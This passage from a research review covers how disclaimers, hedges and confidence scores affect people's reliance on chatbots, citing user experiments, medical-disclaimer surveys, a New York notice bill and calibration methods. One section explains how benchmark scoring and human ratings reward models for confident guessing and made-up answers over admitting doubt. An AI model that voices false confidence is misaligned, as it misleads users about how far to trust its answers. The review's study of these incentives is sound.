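Kıyak and colleagues attribute their result to a "behavioural floor", meaning that their students already relied on the AI too little for a warning to reduce that reliance much. The students gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. The comparison is rough because people choosing between two diagnoses can't move partway towards the advice, so the weight is the share who switch. Still, the explanation is plausible for these students.

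A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the other null results. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph more than half the time, and the pop-ups didn't change that. In the third tissue experiment, people who had the AI's help but no warning made errors on 35% of the critical samples, in a task where unaided people made errors on 4%.

Wording may explain some of the variation. ChatGPT's short two-sentence warning had no detectable effect in either experiment that used it, while the more successful warnings told people to verify the answer, gave an error rate or filled a separate screen. The public also seems to prefer instructions to reminders. Kelley and colleagues had people mark words they liked or disliked in mock notices. In one notice, about four times as many people liked "Verify the results" as disliked it, compared with 1.5 times as many for "AI can make mistakes".

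But people don't necessarily follow the notices they like. Three of the survey's five researchers also work at Google, which has a commercial interest in notices that put less emphasis on mistakes. Spearing and colleagues tried stronger wording, but their long passages about AI's failings lowered trust without clearly reducing the article's influence. Wording also can't explain why the same message worked so much better in the second tissue experiment than in the third.

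A better explanation is that a warning helps mainly when people who take it seriously can find the error. In the tissue task, they only had to look at the cells again, and on a law question they could reread the argument. With the jars, looking more carefully would not reveal the beans hidden behind other beans, and the disclaimer did not improve the ratio. In the second experiment, readers of the economics article had no easy way to tell that a professor and a conference were invented. The correction may have worked because it supplied the knowledge they lacked. The writers could not see how strangers would judge them.

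This explanation is an after-the-fact interpretation of a handful of experiments, and the third tissue experiment fits it badly. The errors in that experiment were easy to see, and about 85% of the warned group reported noticing some, yet the group still followed much of the bad advice. A proper test would give people the same warning on two kinds of task, one where errors are easy to spot and one where they are hard to spot. No experiment described here did this.

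If the difficulty is finding the error, a warning should help more when it tells people where to look. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of the cases where an AI tends to fail. In three domains, these descriptions helped people detect more errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. All the AI's errors in the tissue task involved one mix of colours, so a warning could have named that mix. Companies can write such warnings only if they know where their system tends to fail, which is harder to know for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

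### Loss of effect with repetition

A regular user of a chatbot may see its notice hundreds of times, while participants in experiments see a warning for a few minutes. Spearing and colleagues' sessions took 8 to 10 minutes, and Vicente and Matute's online experiments took 13 or 14. The results of these studies therefore apply best to new users.

Bo and colleagues expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer to wear off through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. A standing warning is especially prone to this because it appears with every answer, right or wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time, a user who checks every answer will find no error in about 19 out of 20. As models improve, checks find fewer errors, and the warning becomes easier to dismiss.

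There is little direct evidence on whether the effect of a standing warning lasts. Some people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues said they had stopped checking AI results as they came to trust them. In the third tissue experiment, both warned and unwarned participants made more errors on the critical samples in the second half of the AI-assisted trials than in the first. Participants may have forgotten the warning, or grown used to an AI that was right five times out of six. But in the first experiment, the students who were told that 20% of the advice was wrong stayed cautious throughout, while those who weren't told followed more of it over time. A specific figure may be easier to remember than a general caution, but the two experiments also differed in their participants.

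*The Transparency Trap* claims to find evidence of "banner blindness", the tendency to overlook notices in familiar positions. For texts about AI, people rated influence at 3.11 out of 5 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. That 0.01-point difference shows nothing about habit, and the study was a single sitting of under ten minutes. To measure habituation, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks and record whether they still checked answers.

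Bo and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could keep disclaimers effective for longer by varying where they appear in the conversation, which makes them less predictable, or by including them only where error rates are particularly high. In the second case, the disclaimer would no longer be a standing warning but a label that gives users information about the answer. Kelley and colleagues recommend against repeating a vague warning after every prompt, at least for regular users, and suggest that newcomers may need more frequent reminders.

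### The decline of medical disclaimers

Researchers debate whether warnings work, but chatbots have largely dropped their medical ones. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports that they gave 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek 500 medical questions and 1,500 images, including mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They submitted each one three times because a model's answers vary.

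The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models when the questions were text. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The researchers consider this a safety concern because people may mistake an answer without a disclaimer for professional advice.

An answer counted as having a warning only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a licensed professional and that its response was no substitute for professional advice. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* notes that telling the user to see a doctor was not enough. The figures cover only the text of the answers, so they would not include a fixed notice elsewhere in a chatbot's interface.

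With a wider definition, the result is almost the opposite. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% contained advice to consult a medical professional, and the advice was more pressing in more urgent cases. GPT-4o did most of the rating, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample of the answers was only moderate to substantial.

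A referral that varies with urgency is more useful than a fixed disclaimer because it helps the patient decide what to do. But the models recommended a professional so often that much of this advantage was lost. Human raters judged online advice to be enough at first for 34% of the questions, yet almost every answer included a referral. Patients who are told to see a professional for both a rash and chest pain have reason to start ignoring that advice, since only the degree of urgency then distinguishes one answer from another.

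Smaller studies of particular conditions found disclaimers far more often than Sharma and colleagues did. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on low back pain. Health disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* examined answers about X-rays of children's hips and counted explicit statements that the model could not give a diagnosis or formal medical advice. GPT-4o included one in 96.9% of its answers, Gemini in 76.8% and Claude in 60.0%.

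Differences in definition can't easily explain that last result, because its criterion was close to the one Sharma and colleagues used. The questions, the models and how the researchers accessed the models may all have contributed. The figure of under 1% is therefore good evidence of a decline on one fixed set of questions, but the rate won't be the same for every patient.

None of these studies measured what patients did with the answers. General warnings have little effect in experiments, so losing a stock disclaimer may matter less than it appears from the numbers, particularly if the answer still tells the patient to see a doctor. The loss would matter more if disclaimers appeared mainly in dangerous answers, because they could then alert patients to the danger. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested for such a link using ten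 fictional cases of acute eye problems. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear correlation with the share that could have harmed the patient.

Sharma and colleagues recommend putting a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to how serious the question is and how likely the user is to misunderstand. The experiments give more support to adapting the disclaimer than to including one in every answer.

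### Laws requiring a notice

Morton reports that no consistent, enforceable rule requires medical disclaimers in AI output across jurisdictions. New York's legislature has gone further than most towards a general requirement by passing bill A3411B on 9 March 2026. The bill would require the owners, licensees and operators of generative AI systems to display a clear notice that the output may be inaccurate. A lawyer quoted in Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement* expected it to be the first law of its kind in the United States if Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. She did not appear to have signed it as of 25 June 2026, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026).

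Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) explains that New York's bill is 30 lines long and would take effect 90 days after enactment. An earlier version required a warning that outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". The New York State Senate's amended summary (2025) refers to a notice rather than a warning and mentions only inaccuracy. The notice must be conspicuous and "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" of the risk.

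The law would probably change little for chatbots that already show such a line, and would mainly affect systems that have no notice yet. Its requirement to inform users consistently also favours constant display, which is when users are most likely to stop noticing a warning. The summary specifies what the notice must convey but not its exact words, so a company could apparently comply with a notice that also gave an error rate, named the system's weaknesses or explained how to check an answer.

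Article 50 of the EU AI Act, as Blanchard and colleagues describe it, is about telling people that they are dealing with AI and making AI-generated content identifiable, not about warning them that the AI may be wrong. Article 14 addresses over-reliance more directly, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Vicente and Matute note that providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their strengths and limits, override their output and stay aware of the human tendency to rely on them too much. A standing notice could remind overseers of that tendency, but in the third tissue experiment, people given a similar reminder still made eight times as many errors as those who worked without the AI.

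## Doubt expressed in the model's own words

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" can vary from answer to answer, unlike a standing warning, so it can show users which answers to doubt. How much hedges help depends on how people respond to them and on whether models use them in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### How people respond to hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

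One group saw the answers without hedges. In the second group, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". All participants could look things up, unlike those in Bo and colleagues' experiment.

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
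|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Desire to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
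| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

These are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions, so the last two rows don't average exactly to the row above them.

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often, lowered their confidence in its answers and raised their accuracy by nearly nine points. All three differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but none was significant.

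The extra accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong. On questions it got right, the groups that saw hedges did as well as the group that saw plain answers. First-person hedges therefore seem to have made people rely on the AI more appropriately as well as less often, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

Even so, the people who never saw the AI's answers were the most accurate. They based an estimated 92.9% of their answers at least partly on their own internet searches, compared with 19.1% for people who saw AI answers without hedges. The AI's answers had replaced a better source, and adding hedges recovered most of the lost accuracy.

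Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording of a hedge matters, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. People's agreement, confidence and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge. The only significant difference was that people wanted to use the system less when the hedges were in the first person.

First-person and impersonal hedges may work differently. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones. With first-person hedges, the gap was smaller (79.5% and 73.4%) and not significant. But people in the first-person group were warier of wrong answers that had no hedge. They got 43.6% of those questions right, compared with 33.0% in the plain group and 32.8% in the impersonal group.

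Participants' comments fit this pattern. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. People may therefore take "I'm not sure" partly as a general warning about the system, and "it's not clear" as a warning about one answer. Kim and colleagues did not set out to test this, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

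The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, and the experiment measured the effect of the wording alone. The hedges prompted some checking. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of unhedged ones.

Hedges also made people less accurate when the AI was right. In those cases, people who saw impersonal hedges answered 94.8% of questions correctly without a hedge and 83.1% with one. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. On those figures, randomly placed hedges would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time, or roughly 70% for first-person hedges. Both limits are rough, but a good model would exceed them, so its hedges would help overall only if they were placed better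 than at random.

### The model's confidence and the user's

Hedges could be better placed if they followed the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the letter it chooses is a fair guide to how often that choice is right. Chatbot users don't normally see this probability, so they have to judge the answer from its wording alone.

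*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users miss as a result. Across its main experiments, 301 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, the answers came with the models' ordinary explanations.

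The researchers scored these estimates using AUC, also called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, which means they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap.

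They also found a calibration gap. People's estimates matched the real share of right answers less well than the models' internal confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, each explanation said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and was either long, short or just that statement. People's confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, so they understood the hedges, but it also rose with length. The long explanations had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, and the bare statements had a median of 9 words across all the models. The added text didn't help people judge the answers, as their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. A hedge at the start of a long, fluent answer may therefore have less effect because of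 the text that follows it.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases in which a participant happened to see "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was medium and "sure" when it was high. In these cases, both gaps were narrower for all three models.

Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions after seeing the AI's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their judgements about the AI but did not make their own answers more accurate. The questions ranged from high-school to professional level, and few participants had the relevant expertise. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Participants could tell from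 a well-placed hedge that an answer was doubtful, but the hedge gave them nothing better to replace it with. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could search the internet, which may be why hedges raised accuracy there.

The questions in these experiments were also unusually hard for the models. The researchers chose questions across a range of model confidence levels, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. With an easier mix, the models would make fewer errors, so there would be fewer for readers to catch with the help of wording matched to the models' confidence.

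In the pilot study *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), six people decided whether to accept a chatbot's answers to quiz questions. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and every answer linked to a source, so participants could check it immediately. The source either supported the answer or was clearly unrelated. Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones.

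Hedges lowered acceptance from 63.3% to 56.7% when the source supported the answer and from 60.0% to 50.0% when it did not. Sohn and colleagues think this suggests that hedges reduce reliance mainly when the source fails to support the answer. But each percentage is based on 60 decisions, so the two reductions differ by only two decisions.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply that people who did not open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of answers with a matching one. These people should have treated the two alike, since they hadn't seen the sources. The finding that hedges prompt people to open sources is plausible and consistent with Kim and colleagues' results, but it needs to be tested in a much larger study.

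### Whether models hedge in the right places

In the experiments described so far, researchers controlled where the hedges went. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined the hedges that models produce unprompted. They asked 142 factual questions of five models with publicly downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

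The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, 39.1% of their answers to complete questions were wrong, compared with 52.0% of their answers to incomplete ones.

Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%). Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

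The hedges were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, though, with an AUROC of 0.56. Suppose someone sees one right and one wrong answer, picked at random, and tries to tell which is which only from whether they contain a hedge. In about 22% of such pairs, only the wrong answer has a hedge, so the person who treats hedges as a sign of error chooses correctly. In about 8%, only the right answer has one, and the person chooses incorrectly. In the other 70%, both answers have a hedge or neither does, so the person has to guess. If half the guesses are right, the person gets about 57% of pairs right. The published figure is slightly lower because the researchers graded wording on three levels.

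Hedged answers were still right 36% of the time, so it would make sense for a user to drop one only for an alternative that is more likely to be right. Unhedged answers were right about 60% of the time, which is far too low for anyone to assume an answer is safe because it sounds confident.

Guessing did not make the models noticeably more tentative. They hedged in 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, which was not a significant difference. Only 5.7% of attempted answers to incomplete questions pointed out the missing context or stated an assumption about it. An answer that began "Assuming you mean Geronimo" would have been much more useful than one that began "I think", because it would have shown the user what to check.

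These results may not apply to the strongest chatbots in normal use. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to its lowest level, and told them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They also deliberately made half of the questions incomplete. Whether an answer counted as hedged depended on fine distinctions, and the two raters agreed only moderately until they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

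Hedges could still be useful if a model gave each one its own consistent meaning. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% confident, users could learn what "perhaps" meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across 11 sets of questions. They instructed the models to hedge when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and checked how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged this confidence across all sentences containing a given phrase.

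Within one set of questions, a hedging phrase's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set of questions, the error rose to 0.26. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so the choice of hedge conveyed little about the model's confidence.

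Most models' phrases ranked in a similar order from task to task, but for many models this was largely because unhedged sentences consistently ranked as the most confident. Without those sentences, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For models like these, whether an answer has a hedge seems more informative than which hedge it has.

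### What "very likely" means

Even a well-placed hedge can mislead if the model uses the words differently from how the reader understands them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the average probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases from psychological research. They then scored each phrase in GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions, choosing the scores that best predicted which answers were right.

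| Phrase | How people read it | GPT-4o's fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "sure" | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |

People read "very likely" as a much stronger claim than "I think", but GPT-4o's answers were more often correct when they contained "I think". Someone who relied on the ordinary meaning of the words would have put more trust in the less reliable answers.

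The fitted scores differ from the share of correct answers, and Duan and colleagues calculated them from only a few hundred questions. The score of 0.00 for "likely" probably reflects a small number of cases. But the mismatch also appeared in a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers interpreted GPT-4o's phrases as people would, the AUROC was about 0.41, which is worse than guessing. With scores fitted to the model, it rose to around 0.6.

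At least one newer model uses probability words much better than GPT-4o. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 estimates of a probability, such as the chance of a flood, and had them choose one of seven phrases to describe how likely the event was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger phrases for higher probabilities, and its choices were close to what experts mean by these phrases.

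The models also had to describe how certain the estimates were, which depended on how tightly the numbers clustered. No model scored above 0.40 on the study's main measure. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, or 0.57 when the researchers measured certainty by the variance of the estimates. All the models defaulted to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers. GPT-5.4 could therefore turn a known probability into suitable words but was much worse at describing doubt about the probability itself. The task supplied the numbers, so it did not test whether the models could judge their own answers.

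Readers don't agree among themselves, either. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), native speakers of seven languages read AI answers hedged to different degrees and gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer seemed to express. In English, the average range was 39% to 61%. A single phrase evidently suggests a broad band of probabilities, so a model can't use it to convey a precise one.

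Speakers of Italian and Hindi read the weakest expressions as more confident than speakers of most other languages did, and speakers of Japanese read the strongest ones as less confident. Only seven to ten people per language supplied usable ratings, so the differences between particular languages are tentative. Still, they suggest that developers who adjust a model's hedges for English readers should also test them in other languages.

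### Why training can discourage doubt

If a model's internal confidence is a better guide to its accuracy than its wording is, one explanation for the gap is how developers test models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess at hard exam questions. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know". Developers who optimise for such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

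Taking points away for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *k*, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is more than zero only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing raises the model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. If it loses 3 points, the model must be more than 75% sure. United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* compares this scoring to that of older versions of the SAT, an American college admission test, which deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of influential benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. They published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating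 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

This argument better explains why models rarely decline to answer than why they rarely hedge. A grader who looks only for the right name gives "Geronimo" and "I think it was Geronimo" the same mark. Accuracy tests therefore don't reward hedging, but they don't necessarily penalize it.

Human preferences may discourage models from expressing doubt. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, using a "reward model" that predicts which answer people would prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. A model can then earn a higher reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting that it doesn't know.

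Steyvers and colleagues suspect that the same process favours long, persuasive explanations, though they did not test this. They also suggest, again without testing it, that once a model has produced an answer, it may generate the text that best fits that answer, much as people convince themselves of a choice they have already made.

Terranova and colleagues' results suggest that later training can do more than suppress doubt. They compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow requests. On multiple-choice questions, tuning made the models' internal probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the confidence they expressed in words or numbers. This expressed confidence was still less well calibrated than their internal probabilities.

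Researchers have tried several ways to improve hedging:

- Some train models on examples in which the wording matches the model's confidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report that one such method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, improved how well hedges matched confidence.
- Others judge a hedge by its effect on readers. Band and colleagues count a statement of confidence as well calibrated if it allows readers to make well-calibrated predictions of their own.
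- Steyvers and colleagues' approach needs no retraining. A developer can read off the model's internal confidence and then prompt the model a second time to write an explanation with suitable wording.
- Duan and colleagues leave the model's words alone and learn what each phrase is worth. Software could then replace a misleading "very likely" with a phrase that people would read correctly, although they did not test this on users.

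All of these methods depend on a good estimate of the model's confidence. If a model has high internal confidence in a wrong answer, faithful wording will make that answer sound certain. Steyvers and colleagues found AUROC scores of 0.75 to 0.78 for internal confidence, so even perfectly faithful hedges would still have missed many errors.

### Developers' written rules

The companies that make chatbots have begun to publish rules on how their models should express doubt. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 version, along with stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, defaults that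 context can override, and they rank below the rule against lying.

That version of the Spec also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedge makes an error less bad but doesn't excuse it, since giving no answer ranks higher. A needless hedge on a right answer counts as a small failure.

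In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and lists needless caveats among the faults of an over-cautious assistant. Both companies therefore want hedges to vary with the model's confidence and see a drawback in using too many.

The rules state aims that a model may not meet. Liu and Cohan's tests included GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the February 2025 Spec, and the meaning of its hedges still varied from task to task.

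### Hedging too much

One objection is that a model that hedges every answer is as uninformative as one that never hedges. This is correct as a point about information. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions. If it hedges all of its answers, none of them, or a random 30, a user who sees an answer knows only that it has an 80% chance of being right. But if it puts the same 30 hedges on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 15 of the 80 right ones, a hedged answer has a 50% chance of being right and an unhedged one has a 93% chance.

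People can benefit from a hedge even when it carries no information. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, the hedges were random, yet people who saw the first-person version searched more and made fewer mistakes. Such a hedge works like a standing warning and has the same weaknesses. First-person hedges on half of the answers also reduced people's desire to use the system, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal".

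Over-hedging becomes a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a model was right 95% of the time and hedged at the rates Sadi and colleagues found: 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. In 1,000 answers, it would hedge about 105 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A user who checked every hedged answer would find no error about nine times in ten, and would still miss the 38 of 50 errors that had no hedge. An accurate model must hedge right answers much less often for its hedges to be worth checking, and must hedge wrong answers more often for users to catch most of its errors.

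## Confidence scores and highlighted words

A confidence score is a number or colour that software can attach to a whole answer, a step in an argument or a single word to show how likely it is to be right. Numbers are more exact than hedges such as "very likely", which readers interpret differently. But an exact number can still be inaccurate, so its usefulness depends on how the system produces it.

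### Where a score comes from

A system that sorts cases into fixed categories, such as rain or no rain, usually calculates a probability for each category, which the developer can display. A chatbot writes free text, so its developer has to derive a score from something else. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews the usual sources, which include token probabilities, the model's stated percentage and agreement among repeated answers.

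A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and software can record the probability the model gave each token it chose. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) scored each word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and converting the average back into a probability. A word whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 gets a score of 0.74, or an uncertainty of 26%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability of the whole word, about 0.41, but scoring words that way would make long ones look doubtful just because they have more tokens.

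A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage as text, and that number may not match how often the model is right.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers name the same drug, the score is 80%. The software has to group answers by meaning, because "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are the same drug. Liu and Cohan used a version of this method in their study of hedges. The method doesn't need token probabilities, which companies don't always provide, but it takes several times as much computing. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also get a high score.

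The source of a confidence score can matter a great deal. Poelitz and colleagues studied a puzzle in which a person described pieces to an AI that had to pick them out. The AI's token probabilities implied 97% confidence on average, but it was right only 53% of the time. When the researchers separately asked for the probability that each candidate piece was the intended one, the scores were much closer to the AI's accuracy. These scores still separated right choices from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

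### How to check calibration

A system's calibration is how well its confidence scores match the share of its answers that are right. To check it, a developer collects answers already known to be right or wrong, groups them by score, and counts the right ones in each group.

| Score shown | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 points |
| 75% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 10 points |
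| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

This system is calibrated at the bottom of the scale and overconfident at the top. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(40 × 0 + 60 × 10 + 100 × 15) / 200 = 10.5 points.

Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a weather service that forecasts a 70% to 80% chance of rain on 50 days in a year. The forecasts look sound if it rains on 38 of those days, but not if it rains on only 20. With a true chance of 75%, anything from about 32 to 43 rainy days would be unremarkable, so a check on 50 cases can expose a large error but not a small one.

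Poor calibration is often easy to correct when the developer has enough past cases. In the table, the developer could replace 95% with 80% and 75% with 65%. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used a more refined version of this correction on a neural network that forecast rain in Australia. The correction cut the expected calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8, while the network's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

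A useful score must be calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The system in the table is right on 141 of 200 questions, so a score of 70.5% beside every answer would be perfectly calibrated but no more informative than a standing warning.

### Why a likely word can be part of a false claim

A token probability measures how likely the model was to write a particular piece of text at that point. This can differ from the probability that a claim is true.

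A word can have a low score because there are other ways to state the same fact. A model may assign a high total probability to words that say a drug makes people sleepy, but split it among "drowsiness", "sleepiness" and "fatigue". Whichever word it writes will have a low score, and a reader may take the highlighting to mean that the drug's effect is uncertain.

Each probability also depends on the text before it. Suppose a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, writing the word in two pieces, "Syd" and "ney". It may have given "Syd" a probability of only 0.3, but "ney" is almost certain to follow. The word's averaged score is therefore about 0.55, which hides the low probability of "Syd". If the model goes on to describe Sydney's harbour, most of the description will score highly because it fits the mistake.

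A model can also learn a common error so well that it repeats the error with high probability. And a claim may depend on one short word, such as "not", which is easy to miss among dozens of coloured words. Word scores are therefore most likely to be useful when a claim depends on a single item, such as a name or a measurement, that is normally written in only one way.

### Highlighted numbers in a search tool

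Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested highlighting on this kind of item. Participants chose which of two sport utility vehicles had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, some used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. Both groups did well on four easy comparisons. On the fifth, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one vehicle, and only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the tool often gave the space with the rear seats up when the task called for seats down.

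All 120 participants in the second experiment used an AI tool. One group saw plain answers. A second saw measurements in red if their token probability was 50% or less and in green if it was higher, and a third saw only the red marks. On the hard comparison, 26% of people with plain answers chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. Accuracy on the two easy comparisons was high in all three groups.

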